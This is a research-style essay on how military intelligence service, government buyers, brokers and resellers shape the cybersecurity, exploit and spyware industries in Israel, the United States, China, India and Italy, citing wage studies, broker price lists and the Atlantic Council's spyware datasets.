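Asali (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Future Earnings*, compared Druze men with other Arab men in the 1995 census. Among those aged 15 to 19, who had not yet completed any service, the Druze earned slightly less than other Arabs, 1,932 shekels a month against 2,040. Among those aged 25 to 34, they earned much more, 3,966 against 3,158. Asali subtracted the gap in the younger group from the gap in the older group and adjusted for schooling, occupation, working hours and where people lived. The estimated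 effect of military service was about 18.5 per cent of wages for men aged 25 to 34 and 23.7 per cent for men aged 35 to 44.

The two groups had almost the same schooling, and neither experience nor moving to another part of the country could explain the difference. Asali concludes that the most likely cause is the people the soldiers met. Asali reaches this conclusion by elimination, and employers who treat service as proof of loyalty would produce the same gap. The government has also long treated the Druze differently from other Arabs. Even so, the effect is large in a population that the army did not pick for ability.

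The benefit seems to be smaller for the majority. In *Military Service and Future Earnings Revisited*, Asali estimated that service raised earnings by 11.6 per cent for Jewish men and 4.6 per cent for Jewish women. The estimate for men relies on a weaker comparison, with ultra-Orthodox men, who differ from other Israelis in much more than military service. Most of the men in these studies had nothing to do with hacking, and a wage rise of a fifth is far less than the gain from founding a billion-dollar company.

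Taiwanese draftees were more likely to start a firm if they served with more men who had already run one, according to *Learning from the Band of Brothers* (Chang, Chi and colleagues, 2024). The study used tax records to follow nearly 350,000 draftees in 1,310 groups. Men in Taiwan draw lots in public for their military units, so they cannot choose whom they serve with. When business experience in a group was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between groups, the other members were 16.5 to 20.7 per cent more likely to start a firm in a given year. If 10 men in 1,000 would normally have started one, about 12 did. Their firms were smaller at the start but grew faster and made better profits in the first year, which suggests that the men had learned something useful and had not just become keener to start a business.

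So contacts made in the army can lead people to found companies, even when selection is ruled out as the explanation. It is less clear how far this applies to Unit 8200. Chang and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among men without degrees from elite universities, who presumably had fewer other ways to learn about business. They also excluded draftees in substitute service, the group most like Israel's technical recruits because some had specialised scientific training. Both points suggest a smaller effect in Israel. But Taiwanese service lasted only twelve months, while reserve duty keeps bringing Israeli veterans together with older colleagues who have already built and sold companies.

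Unit 8200 also has an alumni association with more than 15,000 members, which Cordey describes as unusual among Israeli veterans' groups because it focuses on business rather than on remembering the fallen. Its start-up accelerator, which offers workshops and mentoring to young companies, is open to Arab and ultra-Orthodox founders who never served. These founders get some of the contacts without the military training or selection. If they do nearly as well as the veterans in the same programme, contacts probably matter more than admirers of the army's training and selection assume.

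### The name on the CV

Many Israeli job advertisements ask for a computer science degree or service in a technological unit, according to Swed and Butler. Employers can value that service without knowing what the applicant did, which would be secret anyway, because the army tested several thousand people and selected the applicant. Economists call such a credential a signal. It also helps investors, who must often judge a start-up before it has a product or customers.

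A military unit's name can work as a signal to investors even when the person served in a different unit. Gurvich told Shulman that foreign investors often ask if he served in Unit 8200, which has better publicity than Unit 81, and that he now just says yes instead of correcting them.

Hardly anyone, even in Israel, knew of Unit 8200 or its alumni before Dan Senor and Saul Singer published *Start-Up Nation* in 2009. Veterans now list the unit openly on their CVs, partly because the army wants to attract recruits. Teenagers who hope to found a company have a good reason to compete for a place, so recent recruits are probably more ambitious in business than those of the 1990s, regardless of what the unit teaches them. A study of earlier cohorts would make it easier to separate the effect of the unit's training from that of its recruits' ambition.

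Public fame cannot explain everything, though. The censor did not let the press name Unit 81 until the years leading up to 2021, and by then its veterans had founded dozens of companies. Israeli investors who had served in intelligence knew what the unit was, so it may still have had a reputation among people who could fund its veterans.

Conscription also helps explain the Israeli military's widely quoted first place on Strebulaev's list of organisations whose former members are most likely to found unicorns. The US Army scores 0.6 and the US Navy 0.3, according to Poets & Quants, a business-school news site. American volunteers aren't representative of the population, and many of the country's strongest computer science students never consider enlisting. The Israeli army drafts most Jewish Israelis at 18 and has first choice of the most able. Much of its lead may exist only because successful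 Israeli founders, like most Jewish Israelis, did their military service.

None of the four explanations accounts for the timing. The unit took its modern form after the 1973 war, yet Israel's technology industry was still negligible in the mid-1990s. Paz Tzuk thinks the boom came when foreign investors with large sums to put into new technology found a generation of veterans old enough to use the money. According to Tel Aviv University's *How did Israel become a global cyber-power?*, Eviatar Matania, who founded the government's National Cyber Bureau, dates the turning point to 2010, when prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu visited Unit 8200. Matania ran the policy that followed, so he has some reason to stress it, but he is surely right that the units needed investors and an interested government.

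### Skills and secrets

Most of these companies sell defensive products, which find weak points in a customer's network, watch for intruders or keep an inventory of connected devices. A founder who once broke into networks knows what attackers look for and which precautions hinder them, which is very useful to a defender. This knowledge is not specific to military units, however, and people can also learn much of it in civilian security work.

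The large companies probably depend very little on classified technique, such as a particular flaw that the unit has found or a method it uses to stay hidden. Rappaport left the army in 2010, founded Adallom, and then founded Wiz in 2020. Software makers would have fixed most of the flaws he knew about long before then, and Wiz protects cloud services of a kind that barely existed when he was a soldier. In the Ibex sample, chief executives who sold a company for over $100 million were 38 on average when they sold, so most had probably been out of the army for a decade or more. Someone like Gurvich, who founded Guardicore immediately after his discharge, would have had much more recent knowledge, as reservists do.

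Shulman lists 41 companies founded by Unit 81 veterans, of which only 12 are labelled as security companies. The rest make products such as laser sensors for cars, blood tests and an app for printing photographs. A photo-printing company has no use for secrets about breaking into foreign networks, but it does benefit from its founders' experience of leading a team and delivering a working product, and from former comrades with money to invest.

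Many founders also come from outside these units. Slightly more than half of the founders in the Ibex group of big sales had not served in Unit 8200, though some will have been in Unit 81 or Talpiot. Swed and Butler cite a study in which 85.4 per cent of Israeli technology entrepreneurs were military veterans of any kind, so about one in seven had not served.

A smaller group of companies sells spyware and exploits. Their daily work closely resembles what their founders did in the military, which makes it much harder to distinguish skills from secrets.

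## Do other countries' industries grow the same way?

The NSA employs several times as many people as Unit 8200, and more than 850 businesses around Washington do some cybersecurity work, but the area doesn't have an industry like Israel's. This suggests that training people to break into foreign networks isn't enough to produce one.

Carmel, Byambasuren and Aberman (2018), in *Cybersecurity Startup Founders in Greater Washington, DC*, selected the 177 companies for which cybersecurity was about half the business or more. They found usable information about the founders of 160 of them on LinkedIn, company websites and news sites. At 115 of the 160 (72 per cent), at least one founder had done national security work, either for the government or for a company with government contracts. About half of the 160 had a founder from government, about half had one from a contractor, and a third had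 both.

This 72 per cent covers a much broader group than the Israeli figures do. It includes people who guarded civilian networks for the Department of Homeland Security, and contractors' staff who may never have worked with exploits. The study did not collect data on who had worked on offence. Like the Ibex figures for Israel, it lacks a comparison group. The federal government and its contractors employ so many of the region's security workers that a random group of them might well produce a similar percentage.

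Carmel and colleagues also suggest that a national security background matters even more for companies that become prominent, but their own tables don't seem to support this. Of the 32 companies in their study that appeared on a global list of 500 leading security firms, 65 per cent had a founder with some national security experience. They compare this with 53 per cent of all the companies, a figure their tables give only for narrower definitions. Measured the same way, the figure for all the companies is 72 per cent, so the prominent ones were probably slightly less likely to have such a founder, though the difference amounts to about two companies.

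The companies differ most clearly from Israel's in what they sell. Only 11 per cent sold products, while 33 per cent sold services and 56 per cent sold "solutions", which usually means a mixture of the two. Only 28 of the 177 companies (16 per cent) had raised venture capital, and those were about as likely as the rest to have a founder from national security.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count, so it describes the industry as it was in 2017. Later evidence is thinner. McKinsey's *Making the case* compared security companies in the mid-Atlantic states with those in Silicon Valley and found that the mid-Atlantic companies earned 25 per cent as much revenue on 20 per cent as much investment. Bloomberg Law's *Tech-Savvy Spies Step Out of the Shadows and Into the Boardroom* (2026) describes several recently retired CIA officers who now run companies, but doesn't count them. Investors have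 become keener on offensive work. In the summer of 2026 the start-up Twenty raised $100 million (Dina 2026, *Twenty*) and Cathedral raised $160 million (Constantin 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*).

### The American route

Someone who leaves the NSA can often keep doing similar work for a contractor. Large defence companies such as RTX, Peraton and L3Harris, which owns the exploit developer Trenchant, compete for contracts to support government cyber operations. DeSombre Bernsen reports that many of their staff once worked for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Under some contracts the companies supply people to work alongside a government research team, and under others they supply exploits, either one at a time or for a flat yearly fee that covers everything the company finds.

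Smaller firms do much of the research but struggle to win contracts directly. To bid on classified work, a company needs security clearances for its premises and staff, audited accounts and enough money to survive months without a sale. Many smaller firms therefore work as subcontractors or sell through intermediaries. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw that earns a researcher $100,000 may cost the government between $750,000 and $1 million by the time it arrives.

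This market favors services. A firm that rents out experts with security clearances gets paid within weeks and doesn't need an investor, which is how Carmel and colleagues explain the shortage of venture capital. A product company may have nothing to sell for a year or more. Former officials' most valuable knowledge is of who buys and how the rules work, which is worth a lot in government contracting but little to a bank that wants to protect its network.

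Age probably matters too, because a 40-year-old with a mortgage gives up much more to start a company than a 22-year-old Israeli veteran. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because Israeli veterans can't show investors their old work either. Causation may also run the other way, with founders choosing services because few investors were nearby. McKinsey's figures fit either direction.

Reuters' *This Incubator Is Looking to the Government for Cybersecurity Expertise* (2016) reported the launch of DataTribe, a company that set out to change this. DataTribe is a start-up studio, so its staff help build the companies it funds. Its founders were a former Navy SEAL, a former CIA officer and a Silicon Valley investor. It typically invests about $1.5 million for a quarter of each company, and its office is a few minutes' drive from the NSA. CyberScoop's *Where former spies go to become cybersecurity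 startup founders* compares this model to the one around Unit 8200. Mike Janke, the former SEAL, told CyberScoop that people who left the agencies used to have two choices, a job on the West Coast or a services firm "contracting back to the government".

DataTribe planned to license technology from the NSA and the national laboratories and build companies around it. Ellison Anne Williams spent 12 years at the NSA and got permission through the agency's technology transfer programme to declassify some of her work, according to the Associated Press (2017). She then founded Enveil, one of DataTribe's first companies, with about a dozen former colleagues to sell software that lets customers use data while it stays encrypted. Steven Witt, DataTribe's former CIA officer, and his brother, who worked at the NSA, had earlier built a company called Onyara around a program for handling large flows of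 data, which the agency released in 2014. The brothers left their jobs in March 2015 and sold Onyara five months later for $40 million.

In both cases the agency decided what could leave, and the people who understood the software left with it. Neither product is a tool for breaking into systems. The agency has less control over what Janke calls products "inspired by" a founder's experience. He says that founders may not take anything classified, but the agency cannot vet their judgment about how attackers behave or stop them from using it elsewhere. Dragos, another early DataTribe company, employed former NSA officers to protect power grids and other industrial systems, and their understanding of how such attacks unfold was presumably a large part of the company's value.

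DataTribe was also small. About 240 companies applied in one year, when it had funded three and planned to add four more. Janke told the Associated Press that JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley hired more people from the NSA in a month than DataTribe did in a year. So most of the expertise that left the agency for business probably went into the security departments of large companies, and a count of founders doesn't include it.

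### China recruits from outside

In China the expertise has mostly moved from civilians to the state. DeSombre Bernsen traces this to the hobbyists of around 2000, many of whom were openly patriotic. One group took down the White House website in 2001 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The head of another, the Green Army, founded NSFocus, a security company that now serves the Chinese military. In 2005 the army recruited a student known as Wicked Rose to design hacking tools. Police arrested him in 2009 for crimes inside China, and DeSombre Bernsen thinks he probably got a lighter sentence for agreeing to work for the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. He then founded Chengdu 404, a contractor named in American charges from 2020 over break-ins at more than 100 victims.

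The Chinese state now finds much of its talent through hacking contests. China's ten leading national contests average over 11,000 participants each, while the government-supported US Cyber Open draws about 2,000. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that China's supply of talent dwarfs America's. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, since China has about four times as many people and the same students may enter several contests. The United States also had 16,774 teams, more than any other country, on a website that tracks mainly Western contests.

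The Chinese government's use of the results is more distinctive. In 2018 it effectively banned researchers from travelling to foreign contests and required organisers at home to report any flaws found to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The Tianfu Cup began that year as a Chinese equivalent of Pwn2Own, the best-known Western contest of this type. Its entries went to the ministry, which used some of them against Uyghurs and other minorities. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, reports that the contests have become more secretive. The Tianfu Cup did not take place publicly in 2024, and the Matrix Cup, which offered $2.75 million in prizes that year, published almost nothing about the flaws its contestants found.

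A 2021 regulation extended this to companies. Any firm, including a foreign one, that sells software or network equipment in China must report flaws in its products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. The reporting form encourages companies to add code that shows how to trigger the flaw, which would help anyone who wanted to write an exploit. When an engineer at Alibaba found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, he told its American maintainers, but the company did not promptly tell the government. Regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months.

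The regulation's text lets researchers report a flaw to the product's maker, even abroad, so Recorded Future goes too far in describing it as a ban on telling foreigners. Chinese researchers supplied 27 per cent of the flaws reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. But the government may learn of a flaw before any customer can install a fix, and there is some evidence that it uses this time. In 2017 researchers found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, published flaws late when they were useful to the ministry's own hackers.

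It is harder to tell whether the system has produced a large stockpile. Recorded Future infers that it has from a fall in public reports by Chinese researchers and a drop in the zero-days that analysts attribute to China, from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024. Stockpiling would explain these figures, but so would China getting better at hiding its attacks or its researchers finding fewer flaws.

### i-Soon and the two ways of buying

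i-Soon, a security company in Chengdu, was a small part of this system until somebody published its marketing material and internal chat logs. It sold the Chinese government software for managing attacks, the service of breaking into a target, and data that it had already stolen. Its website listed more than 56 clients, including provincial and city police. It subcontracted for Qi An Xin, one of China's largest security companies, and bought flaws from other firms when its own staff couldn't find them. One of its founders complained in a leaked message about rivals with 10,000 people when "we have a team of 100".

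American contractors usually provide tools or staff, and government operators carry out the attack. i-Soon did the whole job, so its employees got the kind of practice against real targets that people in Israel or the United States mostly get in government service. A police bureau that DeSombre Bernsen compares in size to Pittsburgh's could hire the company without having any hackers of its own.

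DeSombre Bernsen mainly compares how the American and Chinese governments buy exploits. American agencies want exploits that almost never fail and that nobody will notice, so they pay for long testing. Some won't tell a supplier which product they want to attack, because that would reveal the target, so the supplier may spend months on something no one buys. Others object if a supplier sells to another agency. Chinese agencies, including provincial and city ones, sign smaller contracts and pay less. They also worry less about getting caught, since exposure has seldom done their managers much harm.

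Chinese groups also use each exploit for longer. In January 2021 one group was using a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Other Chinese groups began using it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and a day later attackers were using it on a massive scale. DeSombre Bernsen interprets this as the best teams getting an exploit first and passing it down when it is about to lose its value. American agencies more often abandon an exploit once it is discovered. The Chinese practice gives weaker teams experience with good tools and makes it easier for defenders to trace the attackers.

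Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls the American half of this comparison excellent but finds the Chinese half less insightful, because it describes what Americans think about China instead of drawing on interviews with Chinese experts, which he admits would be difficult to get now. A second reason for caution is that many of the interviewees sell exploits to Western governments or used to buy them, and the report recommends that the United States spend more on exploits and simplify its contracts. DeSombre Bernsen also discloses that one interviewee, who runs a military research programme on automating exploits, is her husband. None of this makes the account wrong, and the i-Soon files independently support the part about contractors.

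In China, some expertise also moves from the state to civilians. Military universities teach offensive techniques, and some of their graduates go on to found start-ups. Since 2017 the army has placed staff inside security companies, so knowledge can pass both ways.

### India's training company

Indian companies became known for a cheaper service, hacking for hire, in which a client names a person and the company tries to steal that person's email. *How an Indian startup hacked the world*, a Reuters investigation (Satter, Siddiqui and Bing, 2023), traces much of this trade to Appin, which the brothers Rajat and Anuj Khare started with friends in Delhi in 2003. Appin first ran technology courses and later offered security services. According to the investigation, its clients came to include Indian military and intelligence agencies, as well as private detectives abroad who worked for rich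 people and companies in legal disputes.

This account does not mention the founders having a background in a signals intelligence unit. The state appears as a customer, and Appin taught in its own classrooms. Rajat Khare's lawyers deny that he ever ran or supported a hack-for-hire business. An Indian court ordered the article's removal in late 2023, and the agency restored it the following year after the order was lifted.

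Sumit Gupta worked at Appin before he founded BellTroX, also in Delhi. In *Dark Basin* (2020), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked BellTroX to attempts to break into the accounts of thousands of people on six continents, including journalists, lawyers and environmental campaigners. American prosecutors had charged Gupta in 2015 over an earlier scheme, and he denies wrongdoing. Google's analysts wrote in 2022 that many of the Indian hackers for hire they tracked had previously worked for Appin or BellTroX. So former colleagues left and set up similar businesses, much as the veterans of Unit 81 did, but the Indian founders had shared an employer rather than a military unit.

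Their methods required much less skill than the operation against the arms dealer's phone. The attackers mostly sent messages that imitated a familiar website and asked for a password. They were also careless. Citizen Lab found that they had left the code of their fake login pages publicly online, and that some had tested their system with their own CVs. A company can teach this kind of phishing in a few weeks, and clients kept paying for it because it worked often enough. We can infer little from their success about whether a training company could produce people who find zero-days.

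### Hacking Team

The Italian case involves more difficult work. David Vincenzetti and Valeriano Bedeschi founded Hacking Team in Milan in 2003, and it became one of the first companies to sell spyware to police forces around the world. According to Kushner's profile *Fear This Man* (2016), Vincenzetti taught himself to hack as a teenager and helped run a university's computer network as a student. Alberto Ornaghi and Marco Valleri, two of the company's main programmers, had written Ettercap, a free program for intercepting traffic on a local network. The Milan police, wanting to use Ettercap in investigations, approached the two programmers, The Verge reports in *Meet Hacking Team* (2013). Italy still had conscription when these men were young, so some may have done ordinary military service, but their skills came from universities and hobby projects.

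Hacking Team grew with funding from two Italian venture funds and sold spyware to governments, including those of Ethiopia and Sudan. In 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including the spyware's source code. The leaked emails showed that the company bought some of its exploits from freelancers, so it could sell capabilities that it could not fully produce itself. The security company ESET later found new versions of the spyware and concluded from the coding style that Hacking Team's own developers had written them, not imitators using the leak. In 2019 another Italian security firm bought what remained of the company and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 Memento's chief executive confirmed that spyware researchers had found in attacks on Russian targets was Memento's.

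### Is a military unit necessary?

Companies can sell intrusion without expertise from a military unit. The Indian companies are evidence of this only for simple methods, and Hacking Team relied on outside suppliers for some of the harder work. China is better evidence for the hardest work, because many of its researchers learned at contests and companies to find flaws, and their 27 per cent share of the reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google shows their skill.

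State training isn't sufficient either. The American agencies train people to a very high standard, but the industry that grew up around Washington mostly provided services to those same agencies. This doesn't prove that Israel's units contribute little. An American who left the NSA at 22, with comrades who had already sold companies and investors who recognised the agency's name, might start a company as Israeli veterans do. No other country in this comparison has released as many trained people as young as Israel has, so nobody can separate the effect of the training from the effect of leaving early.

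Every case outside Israel includes a government buyer. The Milan police wanted Ettercap, Indian agencies reportedly hired Appin, Chinese city police paid i-Soon, and American agencies support most of the firms around them. An early government customer may therefore matter more than government training. The comparison can't settle this, because it includes only countries that have such an industry. Egypt, Nigeria and Nepal are among the countries that supply the most hackers to Bugcrowd's reward programmes, but none is known for companies like these. Finding out whether their governments tried to buy from domestic suppliers would help test the idea.

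A strict limit on what people may do after leaving an intelligence agency would affect much of the Israeli and American industries, but it would not have stopped Appin, BellTroX or Hacking Team, whose founders had never worked for one.

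## How do these skills become spyware and exploits for sale?

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the phone's picture handling works for herself rather than for an intelligence agency. Her exploit gets into the messaging app but no further, and she has never met a government buyer. Several companies may stand between her and the official who eventually reads the messages, and each charges for its work.

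### From the researcher to the customer

She will probably sell to a broker, who may sell to a vendor, a government or another broker. Brokers change the exploit very little, because their business is knowing who needs what and whom to trust.

The vendor, which develops spyware and sells it to end users, usually contributes the most to the finished product. It links an exploit to others in a chain, writes the software that records activity and copies data on the target's device, sets up the servers and trains the customer's operators. It must also replace any exploit that stops working, so the customer is paying for a service. Few vendors do all of this alone. Hacking Team, like others, bought exploits from outsiders.

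A reseller sells the finished product, sometimes under a new name, with training or technical support. The government customer then chooses the targets and, in principle, supplies the legal authority.

Much of what outsiders know about brokers and resellers comes from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, particularly its report *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), which draws on interviews with people in the trade in late 2025. *Mythical Beasts* describes how resellers get products across borders that vendors cannot cross openly. Bangladesh, for example, bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from a company in the Intellexa group, which is behind the spyware Predator, through a Swiss firm that operated from the British Virgin Islands.

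A spyware reseller can also learn to make spyware. By 2012, the Italian company RCS Lab was helping to sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. In 2022, security researchers found that RCS Lab was making and selling its own spyware, Hermit.

Interviewees said brokers add 10 to 15 per cent each time they resell an exploit. If a researcher sold an exploit for $100,000 and three brokers each resold it, the last buyer would pay between $133,000 and $152,000. A former White House official told DeSombre Bernsen that the American government may pay $750,000 or more for such a flaw. At 15 per cent, it would take about fifteen resales for brokers' markups alone to reach that price, so most of the difference must come from elsewhere, such as the months of testing and the contractors' overheads. Some of the interviewees were intermediaries themselves, though,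 and had a reason to make their fees sound modest.

Resellers of complete systems may take more. One reseller, MATIC, sold NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau at a markup of nearly $1.5 million.

Roberts and colleagues argue that intermediaries spread these tools but also limit their spread, because markups make the best ones too expensive for smaller states. Intermediaries seem to spread the tools more than they limit them. A state with several million dollars to spend on spyware is unlikely to give up because the price is 15 per cent higher, but without a reseller Bangladesh would probably have got nothing from Israel.

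### Offers and sales

Brokers publish price lists to attract researchers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled the lists that were public in early 2026, including a 2024 list from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, and the last list from Zerodium, the first company to publish a full price chart. TrendAI also runs the Pwn2Own contests, which award prizes to researchers who let the manufacturer fix the flaw.

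| Target | Crowdfense offer (2024) | Zerodium offer (last list) | Pwn2Own prize (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no click by the owner | $5 million–$7 million | $2 million | up to $250,000 for a phone |
| Android phone, no click by the owner | $5 million | $2.5 million | up to $250,000 for a phone |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $85,000–$200,000 for a browser |
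| Windows, no click by the user | $1 million | $1 million | no matching prize |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | none given | outside the contest |
| Home router | $50,000 | none given | $3,000–$25,000 |

A broker offers at least twenty times as much as the contest for control of a phone, though the comparison is rough because the contest prizes cover slightly different tasks. A large part of that premium must be for secrecy.

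Offers for phone exploits have risen. In 2019 Crowdfense offered $3 million for a no-click attack on an iPhone or Android phone, according to Security Affairs. One likely reason is that phones have become harder to break into, so an attacker has to chain more exploits together. The 2024 list predates much of the recent progress in finding flaws with AI. That progress could lower prices by increasing the supply of exploits, or raise them if manufacturers fix flaws sooner.

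These figures are offers, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they are paid. Crowdfense promised up to $9 million "per successful submission", and it decides what counts as success. It prices partial chains case by case, so the researcher with one exploit would get only part of the advertised sum. A high offer also brings the broker publicity and costs it nothing until somebody delivers. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) reported that two convicted felons run IRIS C2, a company that advertises million-dollar payouts for exploits.

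The listed prices could also be too low. The head of Operation Zero, a Russian broker that offered $20 million for phone exploits in 2023, said that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably paying more than they advertised, according to SecurityWeek. He had an interest in making his own offer look less extravagant, but a private buyer who badly needs one exploit may well pay more than the listed price.

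Evidence of actual payments is scarce. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation still in draft, ranks prices by the quality of the evidence and marks every broker's list "OFFER ONLY". Its strongest entries include a leaked Hacking Team invoice to Sudan for €960,000 and a total of $61 million that Mexico's attorney general said the country paid NSO. It gives a lower grade to a report that Saudi Arabia paid NSO $55 million because the report relies on a single news outlet's anonymous sources.

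Most of these payments were for whole spyware systems with support, while the brokers' lists give prices for exploits, so neither is a check on the other. One of the few documented prices for breaking into a phone is the $900,000 that the Australian company Azimuth reportedly earned for getting into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California.

The total size of the market is also unknown. Think tanks and journalists often repeat a figure of $12 billion a year. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) traced that figure to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

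### Counting the companies

That study is the first edition of the Atlantic Council's dataset, the fullest public record of the spyware market. It started with vendors that Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and journalists had already exposed. The team then searched company registers for those vendors' subsidiaries, investors and directors, and included an entity only if at least two public sources identified it.

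The 2024 edition covers 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Of these, 49 are vendors, 179 are individuals, 95 are investors, and the rest are suppliers, partners, subsidiaries and holding companies. The Israeli cluster accounts for 43.9 per cent of the entities, the Italian one for 13.6 per cent and the Indian one for 7.8 per cent.

The Israeli figure reflects the size of the cluster, not sales, although people often read it as a market share. The cluster contains eight vendors, not many more than Italy's six, but it is much larger because the team found many more investors, directors and related companies around the Israeli vendors. Those vendors may have more such connections, but reporters and courts have also examined them more closely than most. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that early versions leaned even more heavily towards Israel because the vendors with the most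 press coverage were there.

Founders of vendors and suppliers were involved in 2.2 companies on average. Some do start one spyware business after another, but the average can overstate this because it counts companies in the same group separately. Tal Dilian, who built Intellexa, is listed with four companies, at least three of which belonged to the same group.

Vendors also change their names, which makes them harder to count. The Israeli vendor Candiru has had five names in nine years. The parent company of Appin, the Indian hacking firm, became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms.

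The second edition of *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extends the record to 2024 and covers 561 entities in 46 countries. Of the 130 additions, only 43 were new in 2024. The others were older entities missing from the first edition, including ten Mexican resellers of Pegasus, some active since 2011, that used vague contracts to hide both the product and its maker's name. The researchers counted a company as active if they found no record that it had closed, even if they also found no sign of activity in 2024, so some of the 561 may exist only on paper.

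The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, the most of any country. The first edition counted 12, but the team later removed the defence company L3Harris because it did not fit the definition of an investor. Better searching explains some of the other growth in the dataset but probably not much of this increase, since all twenty new investors invested in 2024, after the first edition's data ended. But the count doesn't measure how much each invested, and one deal with several participants would raise it as much as several separate deals.

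New spyware vendors still turn up. On 30 November 2026, *UltraMob*, by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, described Android and iPhone spyware that the group linked to Robco, a vendor nobody had publicly identified before. The attackers tricked people with web addresses that imitated those of Italian phone companies, and the iPhone version was still in Apple's App Store when the group found it. Companies that work this way don't need a researcher's exploit, and they may be undercounted because their attacks attract less attention than those that use zero-days.

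Neither edition records military service. The team classified each individual by role, such as founder, director or investor, and the 2024 text mentions only one founder's military background, calling him a "former military official". The share of veterans in the spyware industry is therefore unknown, in Israel and elsewhere. Someone could estimate it by looking up the people named in the dataset, as Carmel and colleagues did with LinkedIn profiles for Washington's companies, though people who sell spyware are probably less open about their past.

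The 2025 edition added a category called "alumni" for cybersecurity companies that share staff or investors with a spyware vendor but do not sell similar products. This makes it possible to trace people who left spyware for ordinary security work, but the edition still does not cover what they did before joining a vendor.

### NSO's former employees

Niv Karmi, Omri Lavie, Shalev Hulio and Eddy Shalev founded NSO Group in Israel in 2010. Its phone spyware, Pegasus, made it the best-known vendor in the world, and some of the people it trained later left to compete with it or to sell something related.

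Yair Pecht and Sharon Oknin left NSO and founded Interionet in 2015. The company makes malicious software for internet routers and can also get into connected devices such as security cameras. An operator who controls a router can watch traffic from every device in a house without breaking into any of them. Joshua Lesher, an NSO shareholder and board member, also sat on Interionet's board. In 2022 Interionet won a contract within a €299 million project to modernise the Belgian police, though its share is not public.

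QuaDream was a more direct competitor. Guy Geva and Nimrod Reznik, both formerly of NSO, founded it in 2016 with Ilan Dabelstein, the former military official. Its product, Reign, was phone spyware like Pegasus. In 2017 QuaDream set up InReach, a company in Cyprus, to sell Reign outside Israel. QuaDream and InReach fell out and were suing each other by 2020. In April 2023 Citizen Lab published an analysis of QuaDream's spyware, and within days QuaDream was reportedly closing, although it remained on the Israeli company register.

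QuaDream made phone spyware, which needs a constant supply of phone exploits, so its founders could use nearly everything they had learned at NSO, including which governments buy and what they complain about. Interionet's founders had to apply their experience to other devices, which would have required some new technical knowledge. There is no public evidence that either company took NSO's code, and they may not have needed it.

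A rule on former soldiers would not have covered this second move, because the founders were leaving a private company. Roberts and colleagues suggest that licensing authorities should ask where a company's key staff worked before. In 2015 that would have achieved little, because the United States did not restrict NSO until 2021 and having worked there did not count against anyone. Such a check would be more useful now. Exposing a spyware company doesn't remove its employees' skills either. When QuaDream wound down, its employees still knew how to build phone spyware and needed jobs.

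After the American restrictions, Hulio said he was leaving spyware, but Gee (2024) found in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* that he was involved in a network of cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues.

### Companies led by senior officers

Press accounts describe Tal Dilian as a former commander of Unit 81 and Ehud Schneorson, a founder of Paragon, as a former commander of Unit 8200. They say Hulio served in search and rescue, not in intelligence. The Atlantic Council's data do not confirm these accounts, and the Israeli army does not publish service records, so outsiders depend on what the men and their former colleagues have told reporters.

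Dilian's contribution at Intellexa seems to have been more commercial than technical. Predator came from Cytrox, which Rotem Farkash and Abraham Rubinstein had started in North Macedonia in 2017. Dilian formed the Intellexa group a year later, combining Cytrox with his own company WiSpear, which intercepts Wi-Fi signals at long range, and Senpai, which analyses data from infected phones. Customers could then buy spyware, interception and analysis from one group. Dilian had run an intelligence unit, so he would have known that agencies need all three.

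The group spread its companies over several countries and used Cyprus to enter the European market. It owned some of its resellers and contracted with others. A European Parliament committee concluded that Greece had helped Predator reach Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that reportedly committed war crimes, abused it. In 2024 the United States sanctioned Dilian, his partner Sara Hamou and five of the companies.

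Schneorson founded Paragon in 2019 with Idan Nurick, Igor Bogudlov and Liad Avraham. Paragon sought American money and customers from early on, attracting investment from two large American venture capital firms, Battery Ventures and Blumberg Capital, and opening an American subsidiary in 2022. AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida, bought Paragon in late 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, an American cyber contractor. Together they earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026). The figure doesn't show how much came from Paragon's spyware, Graphite.

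REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026, which would require it to publish more about its business. Paragon's research and development are still in Israel. Khan and Oribhabor (2026), in *Beware of spyware*, report that the digital rights group Access Now wrote to four pension funds about their investments in AE Industrial, so some people's retirement savings may depend partly on spyware sales.

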